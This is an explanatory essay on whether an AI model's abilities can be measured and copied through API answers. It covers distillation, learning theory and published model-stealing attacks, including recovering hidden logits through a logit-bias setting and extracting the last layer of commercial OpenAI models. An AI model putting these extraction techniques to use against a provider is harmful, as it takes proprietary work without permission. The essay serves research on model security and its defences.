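# Measuring and copying an AI model's abilities through its answers

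## What can be seen of a model from outside, and the argument built on it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer piece by piece. The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, a programming interface that lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs. Researchers call this black-box access because the customer sees the inputs and outputs but not the computation in between. Each input is called a query, and a query together with its answer is called an exchange.

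A customer can grade a model's answers to learn what the model can do. A customer can also train another model on those answers, which engineers call distillation. Some people conclude from this that no company can sell the use of a model without gradually handing over the abilities that made it worth buying. Whether they are right depends partly on experimental results, and also on what counts as an ability or a copy and how much of the model an outsider can see.

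### From the weights down to the text

Full access to a model means having its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. They determine how the model responds to every input, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer, train it further, or inspect its intermediate computation. Some developers publish their weights, but the makers of the strongest systems mostly do not. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) described the most powerful models of its time as closed and accessible only through queries.

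The logits are one level down. A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities: the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where z is the score and T, the temperature, sets how evenly the probability spreads. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A user who saw all the logits would know how close every other token came to being picked at each step of an answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the kinds of access that outside testers might get. They class logits and log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) as "grey-box"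 access, and warn that a tester could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

Providers that return scores at all tend to return them only for the few most likely tokens, and *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that the cutoff differs between providers. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) put the limit at five per position, while *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a documentation page for OpenAI's Java library, gives twenty. Even three scores show how far the model's answer leads the alternatives, which the answer alone does not. In a worked example in Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, the model outputs "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, followed by "Positive" at −4.8219 and "Negative" at −5.6293, or probabilities of about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%.

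Many commercial APIs do not provide token scores, according to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), and access may be shrinking. In a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer reports that these models return no log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. This is one user's account, not a statement by Google.

Providers also limit how much of a model's text the customer can see. Current models write a reasoning trace, often a long one, before they answer. In a sample response printed in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The customer pays for those tokens and can count them but cannot read them, though OpenAI provides a summary on request. This practice began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* described the invisible "reasoning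 tokens" as the most interesting new feature. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models returned only a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the feature, no setting now returns the raw trace, a separate model writes the summary, and the newest models return no reasoning text by default. Some of these models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Anyone running an open-weight model can still read the raw trace, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process it for OpenAI's own open-weight model.

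So a paying customer ordinarily sees only text, or text with a summary. The same is usually true of professional testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

A customer can recover some of what the provider withholds by repeating queries. Sending the same question a thousand times and counting the answers gives an estimate of an answer's probability without access to the logits, though this takes a thousand queries where one would be enough if the provider disclosed them. Counting answers cannot recover a hidden reasoning trace in the same way, which is one reason the trace matters so much to the dispute over copying.

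### What it is for a model to be able to do something

A wine glass sitting untouched in a cupboard is still fragile, meaning that it would break if something struck it hard enough. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, and two recent accounts treat the abilities of AI models as dispositions.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they assume that present models are not agents. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, make the idea quantitative. They write p(v | π, θ) for the probability of a behaviour v, given features π of the situation and fixed properties θ of the system. They define a capability as how this probability changes as the task gets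 harder, and a propensity as how it changes with incentives, such as whether a request looks malicious. When a model refuses a question, an outside tester therefore learns something about its propensities but not whether it could have answered.

On either account, a test score is evidence of an ability, not the ability itself. Harding and Sharadin give the example of testing whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. An examiner shows him some vases and compares his verdicts with what the examiner already knows about them. Kevin's score is evidence of the ability only if the test resembles the task in question. If the examiner used Yuan vases instead, his success would be evidence that he can judge Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

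Voudouris and colleagues go further and deny that the usual score measures a capability at all. Suppose two models each get 70% on a test of addition. One is perfect up to six digits and fails beyond that, while the other makes random mistakes on sums of every length. Their abilities are quite different, and you can learn almost nothing from the 70% about how either will do on nine-digit sums. Voudouris and colleagues want testers to say in advance what makes a task hard, vary it, and plot how success falls as the task gets harder. This is a demanding standard, and they concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes problems hard for language models. But they object to how people test, not to testing from outside. They say that measuring a disposition does not require explaining the mechanism inside, just as finding the force that breaks a glass does not require a theory of glass.

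An outsider who tests a model through an API may be measuring the whole product rather than the model alone. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, from tokens to logits, and treat everything around it as background conditions, including the sampling procedure, content filters, and instructions the provider inserts before the user's first message. They add that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. An API customer cannot vary most of the background conditions, so by that standard the customer is testing the product, including its filters. The weights may fully contain a skill that the product lacks because a filter blocks it.

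### Distillation, and three standards for a copy

To distil a model, called the teacher, a developer sends it many prompts, records its answers and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce them. For each token of a recorded answer, the student computes its own probabilities, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss −Σ y_k log f_k, where f_k is the student's probability for token k and y_k is the target. If the developer has only the text, the target is 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for all the others. If the developer has the teacher's probabilities, those become the target. In Google's example, the student would then learn from a single exchange that "Positive" was a little more plausible than "Negative".

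Much distillation is ordinary engineering. Developers shrink their own large models this way, and OpenAI sells tools for it, as the Washington think tank CNAS points out in CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Adversarial distillation is the same procedure applied to another developer's model without permission. (CNAS uses the term more narrowly, for unauthorised extraction from American systems on behalf of foreign adversaries.)

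*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates three standards that people often confuse when judging a copy of a model. Accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the right answer on a task drawn from a stated distribution. Fidelity is the probability that it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. Functional equivalence, the strictest, requires the same output on every possible input.

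A copy can do well on accuracy and badly on fidelity. Take five multiplications:

| Question | Correct | Original | Copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 × 8 | 56 | 54 | 56 |
| 6 × 9 | 54 | 54 | 56 |
| 9 × 7 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 8 × 6 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 12 × 12 | 144 | 144 | 144 |

The original and the copy each get four out of five problems right, so they are equally accurate, but they miss different problems and agree on only three. This copy would satisfy a rival who wants a product that can multiply numbers, but not someone who wants to study the original's weaknesses by testing the copy instead.

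Fidelity is hard to reach even under very favourable conditions. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small classifier of clothing images using the original's own training images and procedure, so that only chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the examples differed. Copy and original agreed on about 93.4% of test images, in a task where accuracy was about 90%, and on about 60% of inputs of pure random noise. These figures should not be applied to language models, where one would first have to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. But in language models too, the training data leave some outputs undetermined, and chance differences in training determine them.

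For many networks, it is impossible in principle to recover the original's exact weights from its behaviour. In a common type of network, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out leaves the outputs unchanged, so no set of queries could tell the two versions apart. The case for copying abilities requires accuracy, not the exact weights.

### The argument in four steps

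With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. An ability shows in behaviour.
2. A sample of behaviour estimates the whole.
3. The recorded sample is also training data.
4. A student trained on that data acquires roughly the same ability.

Therefore, selling access to a model also sells its abilities.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume in *JUDGESTEALER* that black-box access exposes a model's valuable capabilities to extraction. CNAS argues that even companies that have spent heavily on guarding their weights remain vulnerable, because others can copy a model's abilities from its answers without obtaining the weights.

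The dispositional account almost directly implies that an ability shows in behaviour under suitable conditions, but an outside observer cannot always create those conditions. Voudouris and colleagues describe a system that could explain how to synthesise a harmful chemical but does not do so in any test that anyone may ethically run. A customer is in a similar position with anything a model's filters block.

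Testers estimate a model's overall ability from a sample of tasks, much as pollsters estimate public opinion from a sample of people. If the tasks are drawn at random from a population the tester can describe, the success rate on the sample approximates the rate in the population, and about a thousand tasks are usually enough to estimate it to within three percentage points. But nobody can list every task for a model that does "anything you can type", and Charnock and colleagues observe that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover such a large space of inputs. The results then depend on which prompts and techniques the tester tried.

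The premise that a recorded sample is also training data is hard to dispute, because the same log of prompts and answers can be marked or trained on. Imitation is even easier than marking in one respect, because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But copying a skill may take far more data than measuring it. A thousand exchanges may be plenty for estimating the teacher model's success rate but far too few for teaching a student model the skill.

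The argument therefore depends mostly on its last step, where "roughly the same ability" can express much stronger or weaker claims. The whole argument can be split into three claims. The *measurement claim* is that an outsider can find out from answers what a model can do. The *narrow copying claim* is that a student trained on answers to certain kinds of task will do about as well as the teacher on new tasks of those kinds. The *broad copying claim* is that the student will also match the teacher on kinds of task that nobody sampled. Suppose someone trains a student on a model's translations of French contracts. They rely on the narrow claim if they expect good translations of new French contracts, and on the broad claim if they also expect sound legal advice or good translations of Hungarian poetry.

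Evidence for the narrow claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the broad one. Sun and colleagues, for example, train a student model to copy how large models grade other models' answers, and they test it on grading. Success on that test shows that one skill can be copied through an API. The unqualified statement "Selling access sells the model's abilities" sounds like the broad claim.

The narrow and broad claims differ less in practice than on paper, because the copier chooses the questions. CNAS stresses that a developer can target particular skills by deciding what to prompt and how often, so a copier who wants Hungarian poetry can ask for it. If the queries cover a large enough share of possible tasks, many narrow copies begin to look like a broad one. The broad claim then matters for tasks the copier cannot afford to ask about or has not thought of.

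Each claim has opponents. Voudouris and colleagues dispute the claim about measurement, arguing that an average over a convenient set of questions does not measure a capability, however many questions the set contains. Sceptics of narrow copying argue that a student trained on finished answers learns the teacher's style more readily than its competence, especially when the provider withholds the reasoning. Critics of broad copying object that answers constrain a student only in the areas someone asked about, and that elsewhere it falls back on its own earlier training. Learning theory also describes worst cases in which no feasible number of queries would be enough. Some people accept that much can be copied but still reject the conclusion about selling access. They argue that a provider can monitor its customers, limit what they see and make a useful copy cost more than it is worth.

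## The case that enough answers give an ability away

The theoretical case for copying goes back to 1984, when the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave a mathematical definition of learning from examples that is still standard. A learner sees inputs drawn at random from some distribution, each with its correct output, and forms a rule for predicting the output. It succeeds if, with high probability, its rule is wrong on only a small fraction of new inputs from the same distribution. When a student model learns from a teacher model, the teacher's answers take the place of the correct outputs.

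### How many examples a learner needs

Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate rules, and one of them matches the teacher exactly. The learner throws out every rule that disagrees with the teacher on any of m random examples. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad rule agrees with the teacher on one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and on all m with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below N·e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, about (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough.

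With a million candidate rules, and with ε and δ both at 1%, this comes to about 1,840 examples. A billion candidates would take only about 690 more, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of N. So a modest number of exchanges can single out one rule among a very large number.

This reasoning is less useful for neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, for which the formula gives a requirement of about 1.1 trillion examples. That is a worst-case guarantee, and networks usually learn from far fewer, so a copier can't use counting rules to work out how many answers to buy.

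Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, bound the gap between a student's average loss on the exchanges it trained on and its average loss on new ones, without having to count rules. If the answers are independent, then for many types of network with limits on the size of their weights, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of exchanges, so four times as many exchanges halve it. A student with a small gap can still be a poor one, because a student too weak to fit the teacher's answers will do badly on both old and new exchanges.

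These guarantees cover new inputs only if those inputs come from the same distribution as the queries. They therefore support the narrow copying claim but are not enough on their own to support the broad one.

### What choosing the questions adds

Valiant's learner is given its examples, while Dana Angluin studied learners that choose what to ask. Her 1987 algorithm, L*, reconstructs a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves among a fixed number of internal states, and then accepts or rejects the string. The learner can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string. It can also propose a complete reconstruction and receive a counterexample if the reconstruction is wrong. In 1988 she compared what a learner can do with several types of question. An API customer can ask about particular inputs but can't expect the provider to supply counterexamples.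 The customer can instead test the reconstruction on random inputs, but the copy will then be only approximately right.

Choosing which questions to ask can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone whose income is above a secret cut-off between $0 and $102,400. A customer who asks about the midpoint, and then keeps halving the remaining range, locates the cut-off to within $100 in ten questions, while one who sees only decisions about random applicants needs about two thousand of them to do as well.

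In some problems, choosing makes learning feasible at all. Take a device with 100 switches that reports whether an odd or even number of the switches in some secret subset are on, and that gives the wrong report 10% of the time. Computer scientists call this the noisy parity problem, and they widely believe that no efficient method can find the subset from reports on random switch settings. But a customer who controls the switches can turn on one at a time, ask fifteen times and take the majority answer. After 1,500 questions the customer knows the whole subset with more than 99% probability. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, point out that even very simple text generators can contain puzzles of this type, which is a reason to study copiers who ask questions instead of copiers who merely collect text. (There are also functions that stay out of reach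 however well the copier chooses.)

### Three answers that determine every other answer

A handful of answers is enough to recover some models completely. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied online services that trained small models on customers' data and returned predictions through an API. Many of these models used logistic regression, which outputs a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the list of inputs, w a list of weights and β a constant called the intercept. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal w·x + β, so each probability the service returns gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept.

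Here is a model with two inputs, and so three unknowns:

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + β = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + β = −2 |

The intercept is −1 and the weights are 2 and −1. The customer can now work out the answer for an input nobody has asked about, such as (3, 2). The log-odds are −1 + 6 − 2 = 3, giving a probability of about 0.953. This is the broad copying claim in its purest form, since three answers determine the answers to every other question.

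Copying a logistic model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues trained such models on public datasets to stand in for proprietary ones, and recovered them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They also copied a model on Amazon's service that recognises handwritten digits, using 650 queries that took 70 seconds and cost about seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The number of queries depends on how many unknowns the model has, not on how much data it was trained on, so copying a model can cost far less than training it.

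The attack relies on knowing the target model's type. Tramèr and colleagues learned this from the services' documentation, or guessed it and checked whether the resulting copy matched the original.

The attack also relies on the probabilities, but it doesn't need many digits. If the service in the example rounds to two decimal places, the same calculation gives weights of about 1.99 and −1.00. With one decimal place it gives 1.69 and −1.35, a much poorer copy. In the experiments, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than using only yes-or-no answers.

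Suppose the service returns only yes or no, with yes meaning a probability above one half. The three queries in the table now return no, yes and no, and infinitely many models fit those answers, so the customer has to look for the boundary between yes and no. By repeated halving, the customer can find that the answer changes when the first input is 0.5 if the second input is 0, and when the first input is 1 if the second is 1. Those two points determine the boundary line. Finding each to within a thousandth takes about ten queries, for a total of about twenty instead of three. Even with unlimited queries, the customer can't recover the probabilities from yes-or-no answers. A model with intercept −2 and weights 4 and −2 has the same boundary and so gives the same answer to every input, but its probability at (1, 0) is 0.881 instead of 0.731.

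On their two-class models, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for this kind of boundary search, or 50 times as many as with probabilities. They needed fewer when they trained a rough copy, queried the original on the inputs where the copy was least certain, and retrained. With this strategy, the copy matched the original on over 99% of inputs after 827 queries on average. Logistic models with more than two classes took about 100 times as many queries without probabilities as with them. For small neural networks with twenty hidden units, an average of 108,200 label-only queries produced copies that matched on 99.2% of test inputs. With probabilities, about 5,400 queries had been enough for more than 99.9%. Withholding the probabilities therefore greatly increased the number of queries needed to copy a model, but did not prevent copying.

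Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to language models that grade other models' answers, using only the grades that come back as text. Their method ranks candidate questions by how unsure the current student is, how different the question is from the others, and whether it might expose a bias in the judge. It also uses each answer more than once. If a judge scores ten essays separately, the copier can work out from the scores which essay wins in each of the 45 possible pairs, without asking the judge to compare any of them. Comparisons derived this way agreed with the judges' direct comparisons about 89% of the time.

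### The regularity in a language model's scores

A logistic model is easy to copy because it has few unknowns. A language model has billions of weights, too many to solve for from a few hundred answers. Any argument that it can be copied must therefore rely on some regularity in its outputs, and the best-understood regularity comes from its last layer.

Just before it picks a token, a language model condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed table of weights to produce logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. For example, some versions of Meta's LLaMA have a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

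Imagine a model with only two numbers in its hidden vector and five tokens in its vocabulary. Its logits after four prompts might be these:

| Prompt | tea | milk | rain | snow | mud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | −3 | −4 | 3 |

Row C is A + B, and row D is 2A − B. Every new row will also be some mixture of A and B, however many prompts the customer adds, because the model computes each row from only two numbers. Mathematicians say the table has rank 2. If a fifth prompt gives 6 for "tea" and 2 for "milk", its row must be 3A − B, so the other three logits must be −3, −5 and 4.

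Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into an attack on commercial models. They sent random prompts, recorded the logits for each as a row, and counted how many rows were linearly independent. That number equals the length of the model's hidden vector. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden vector has 2,048 numbers, the method's estimate was 2,047, plus or minus one.

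The commercial APIs did not return all the logits, so Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias to four unlikely tokens lifted them into the top five, alongside the original top token. If the bias is 50 and a boosted token scores 43 above the original top token, it would score 7 below it without the bias. Repeating this four tokens at a time recovers all the logits, up to an added constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

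For under $20 in total, the researchers recovered the complete last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They did not extract the last layers of these two versions, which they estimated would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000. The recovered layers do not exactly match the originals because, as in other networks, some changes to the weights cancel out and leave the outputs the same.

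Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers' suggested remedies included removing the bias setting and refusing requests that combined it with log-probabilities. Removing only the log-probabilities would not have been enough, because the researchers could still recover each logit using the bias setting and the single token that the model picked. They could do this by adjusting the biases until the model picked a different token, which took fewer than four queries per logit on average.

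Knowing the last layer helps little in copying a model's abilities, because the layers below it do the skilled work of computing the right hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, and they wrote that learning the last one had no immediate practical consequences. The finding matters more because it shows that the outputs of a model with billions of weights can follow a simple pattern, which an outsider can find without knowing the weights.

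### From single tokens to whole texts

A low rank in the table of next-token scores constrains only one token at a time, but an ability usually shows in a whole answer. Several theorists have therefore asked whether a similar pattern holds across entire texts, and whether someone copying a model could exploit it.

Liu and Moitra imagine a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability that the model follows that beginning with that continuation. The table is far too large to write down, but they assume it has a low rank S, meaning that every row is a combination of S basic rows. This is true of any hidden Markov model with S states. Such a model moves at random among its states and emits a symbol at each step, and its future depends on the past only through its current state.

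In their setting, each query lets the copier choose any beginning and returns one randomly sampled continuation, as plain text without scores. They prove that an algorithm can learn the model with a number of queries and a computing time that grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the precision the copier wants. With high probability, the copy's distribution over texts is within a chosen distance η of the original's in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event. If η is 0.01 and the original produces a text containing a valid proof 60% of the time, the copy does so between 59% and 61% of the time. The copier can then generate any number of texts without further queries.

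The algorithm finds a set of basic beginnings whose continuations can be combined to match those of any other beginning. To write a new text, it tracks the mixture of basic beginnings that matches the text so far, updating it after each symbol. Small errors in the mixture would normally multiply at every step until the text was nonsense, so the algorithm also solves an optimisation problem at each step to pull the mixture back to a proper probability distribution. Earlier work had managed this only for models that satisfied a further condition. Liu and Moitra removed that condition. Angluin's L* reconstructs automata, and their result extends this kind of reconstruction to random text.

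This theorem needs only text, but its other assumption may not fit modern language models. Hidden Markov models are a poor stand-in for them, and nobody has shown that a modern model's probabilities form a low-rank table. A polynomial number of queries can also be very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a number that grew with the square of the vocabulary size would already reach ten billion. The copier must also be free to choose the first part of the answer as well as the question. A chat service that always writes its own answers from the start does not allow this.

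A different table fits real models better. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) fill it with logits instead of probabilities. Each row is again a beginning, each column combines a continuation with one next token, and each entry is that token's logit after the beginning and continuation. They computed parts of this table for a range of open models, using up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations. None of the tables had exactly low rank, but low-rank tables approximated them well, and the approximation did not get noticeably worse as the tables grew.

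To measure this, they used singular values, which give the size of each successive independent pattern in a table. In the open model OLMo-7b, the size of the i-th pattern fell roughly as i^−0.536. The squared error left after keeping the r largest patterns is the sum of the squares of all the rest. If the exponent is above 0.5, that sum stays finite however large the table gets, so a fixed number of patterns can reach any chosen accuracy, whereas below 0.5 the number has to grow with the table. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.374 before training, so training produces the faster decline. But 0.536 is only slightly above 0.5, and applying the result from 10,000 beginnings to all possible texts is an extrapolation.

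Golowich and colleagues also used the pattern to generate text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted mixture of other prompts, some of them strings of randomly shuffled tokens. They then generated a continuation of the target by querying the model only on those other prompts and mixing the logits. Across fifty prompts from Wikipedia, with continuations of fifteen tokens, the results were closer to the model's own predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint of the same model. This is some evidence for broad copying, because answers to unrelated prompts carried information about the target. The evidence is limited because they had to query the target prompt itself, followed by various continuations, to find the weights. They expect a copier could get the weights from some other model, but left that for later work.

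They also proved that a model whose logit table has rank exactly d is equivalent to a simple machine. It stores d numbers, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and computes the next token's logits from the result. A copier who learned those matrices would have the whole model. But even with d = 2, such a machine can encode the noisy parity problem, so learning it from random samples of text is believed to be infeasible in the worst case.

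The follow-up, by Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, gives a method that uses more than samples. The copier may submit any sequence and receives the logits of every token that could come next. The algorithm works by trial and correction:

1. Build a provisional copy that agrees with the teacher on a small set of test continuations.
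2. Let the teacher write texts, and compare the copy's logits with the teacher's along the way.
3. If they disagree on some continuation, add it to the test set and start again.

In a table of rank d, each disagreement reveals a direction that the test set had missed. Only about d directions can be missed at each position in the text, so the corrections eventually end, and the copy is then close to the teacher in total variation. For models of approximately low logit rank, the theorem bounds the final distance by a polynomial in the approximation error, the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length.

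Golowich and colleagues call this the first complete learning guarantee for a class of distributions that plausibly includes modern language models, but they concede one large gap. The theorem needs the approximation error to fall as 1/d^C as the rank d rises, for some sufficiently large constant C. In OLMo2-1b, on passages of 1 to 20 tokens, the error fell as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about a thousand times higher, and the theorem's bound gets looser as the rank rises. So the theorem does not yet apply to the models that inspired it. The researchers also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy produced readable sentences that made little sense, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

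The other gap is between logits and text. Suppose that after one prompt a model chooses between two tokens with logits 40 and 0, and that after another prompt the logits are 40 and 20. The customer almost always sees the same token in both cases, because even after the second prompt the other token appears only about once in half a billion tries. But the algorithm builds new predictions by scaling and adding rows of logits. If it scales both rows down by a factor of 40, the less likely token has a probability of 27% in the first case and 38% in the second, so a difference that was invisible in the text becomes large. Golowich and colleagues give this type of example to explain why they could not simply estimate the logits from samples. A few scores per token don't meet the theorem's assumptions either, and when the provider hides the reasoning trace, the customer sees the prompt and the answer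 but not the tokens between them.

Neither theorem rules out copying from text alone. Liu and Moitra show that text is enough to copy one class of models, but nobody has proved anything similar for a class that resembles today's models. The existing results cover either a realistic type of access or a realistic type of model, and none covers both.

Even a complete theorem of this type would guarantee less about abilities than it seems to. Total variation compares whole texts, weighted by how often the teacher would write them without a prompt. At a distance of 0.01, the copy could be entirely wrong after any opening that begins less than 1% of the teacher's unprompted texts, and almost any real question is much rarer than that. A copier could instead aim for accuracy on a chosen mix of prompts, but the guarantee would then cover only prompts from that mix, which is the narrow claim again.

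### Why a teacher's answers may be better data than the web

Few copiers will run any of these algorithms. Most will train a student model on text from a stronger one, and a practical reason to expect this to work is that a strong model's answers are cleaner training data than the web. Someone searching online for worked examples of long division finds correct solutions mixed with wrong ones, unfinished ones, and exercises with no solutions. A strong model answers the question the copier asked, mostly correctly and in a consistent format. If its reasoning is visible, the copier also gets the steps.

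A simple calculation shows why clean examples might matter. Suppose that 55% of web pages give the right answer to some question and 45% give the same wrong one. A student that learns these proportions and samples from them will be wrong 45% of the time. It could do better by always choosing the more common answer, but it would need more than 500 independent pages to be 99% sure which one that was. If a teacher is right 95% of the time, three independent answers are enough. Real students learn from many related questions at once, so these numbers don't predict how many examples they would need, but they do need more examples when the examples are noisy.

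Because the copier chooses the questions, the data can also cover exactly the tasks that matter, including ones the web may have very little about. This works best for a single skill such as mathematical reasoning. Diao and colleagues note that copying a model's general ability to follow instructions takes queries from many domains and typically a much larger budget.

Clean data can still be wrong. Mistakes by many authors partly cancel out, but a teacher model that has learned something wrong will tend to repeat the mistake however often it is asked. A student model that learns only by imitation is therefore limited to roughly the teacher's level, which is all the copier needs. For arithmetic and computer code, the copier can also run a program to check the answers and discard the wrong ones before training.

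## The case that answers give only a partial imitation

All the results in favour of copying assume some regularity in the teacher, such as a low-rank table of logits. Without such regularity, a customer who can ask a program anything may still be unable to work out how it answers. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a small program he had set up on a Manchester computer. Given any sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to "predict any replies to untried values".

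### Functions that questions cannot reveal

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali quote Turing's challenge in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986) and show how to build programs that meet it. A pseudorandom function turns one string of k bits into another, using a secret key that is also k bits long. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but the outputs look random to anyone without it, even someone who chooses the inputs. They describe this as an exam. The learner asks for the outputs on any feasible number of inputs, then picks a new input and sees two strings, the true output and a random one. No efficient learner can tell which is which noticeably more than half the time.

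The construction uses a generator that stretches k random bits into 2k bits that look random. It applies the generator to the key and keeps the first half of the result if the first bit of the input is 0, or the second half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to the half it kept, chooses a half according to the second bit, and repeats this for each remaining bit. A 128-bit input takes 128 quick steps, but there are 2^128 possible paths, and a customer sees the ends of only a few. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe there are.

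The difficulty is computation rather than a shortage of data. With 2^128 possible keys and ε and δ both at 1%, about 9,300 examples are enough to single out a good rule, according to the counting formula for candidate rules. But checking every key at a billion billion per second would take more than ten trillion years.

Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, found the same obstacle in much simpler devices. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make any number of examples of decryption by encrypting her own messages and pairing each result with the original. If she could learn from these examples to decrypt other people's messages, she would break the system. Kearns and Valiant show that logical formulae, finite automata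 and shallow threshold circuits, which they regard as simplified neural networks, can all express tasks of this kind. An efficient method for learning any of these classes from examples would break the widely used RSA cryptosystem, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guesses.

An API customer chooses the questions, whereas the eavesdropper doesn't choose which encrypted messages to see decrypted. Choosing helps with finite automata, which Angluin's earlier algorithm can learn. But *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) found that it doesn't help with logical formulae or threshold circuits, because some cryptosystems are believed to stay secure even if an attacker first obtains decryptions of any messages they like. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) extends this kind of result to regular expressions, the search patterns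 that programmers use every day.

These worst-case results show that some members of a class are too hard for any efficient learner, but not how hard the ordinary members are. The teacher's developer found its weights by training on data. If one of the teacher's skills looked random to every efficient learner, the developer's own training would probably have failed to find it too.

This reply is weaker where the developer had information that the customer lacks, such as worked solutions to problems for which the customer sees only final answers. In the extreme case, a student could learn to carry out a published encryption method but not learn a private key that the teacher never reveals.

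The copier also rarely starts from nothing. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, consider a student that already computes the right features of a text and only has to learn how to weight them. Ordinary training on the teacher's texts then recovers the teacher's distribution efficiently, with a squared error roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of texts. A student trained on much of the web is probably closer to this situation than to the eavesdropper's, although nobody has shown that its features are the right ones.

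### What nobody asked about

A model's answers show only the skills that the questions test, even if the model is perfectly learnable. Kearns and Valiant point out that a learner may "ignore" examples too rare to turn up in training, because they contribute almost nothing to its error. If some of those examples involve a useful skill, the copy may lack it.

Suppose a copier records the answers to 100,000 ordinary customer requests, and one request in 20,000 involves reading Ottoman land registers. The record will contain about five examples. If the student fails on all such requests, its average accuracy falls by at most 0.005 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 ordinary requests has only a 5% chance of including one. If a skill comes up once in a million requests, the copier has a 90% chance of recording no examples of it.

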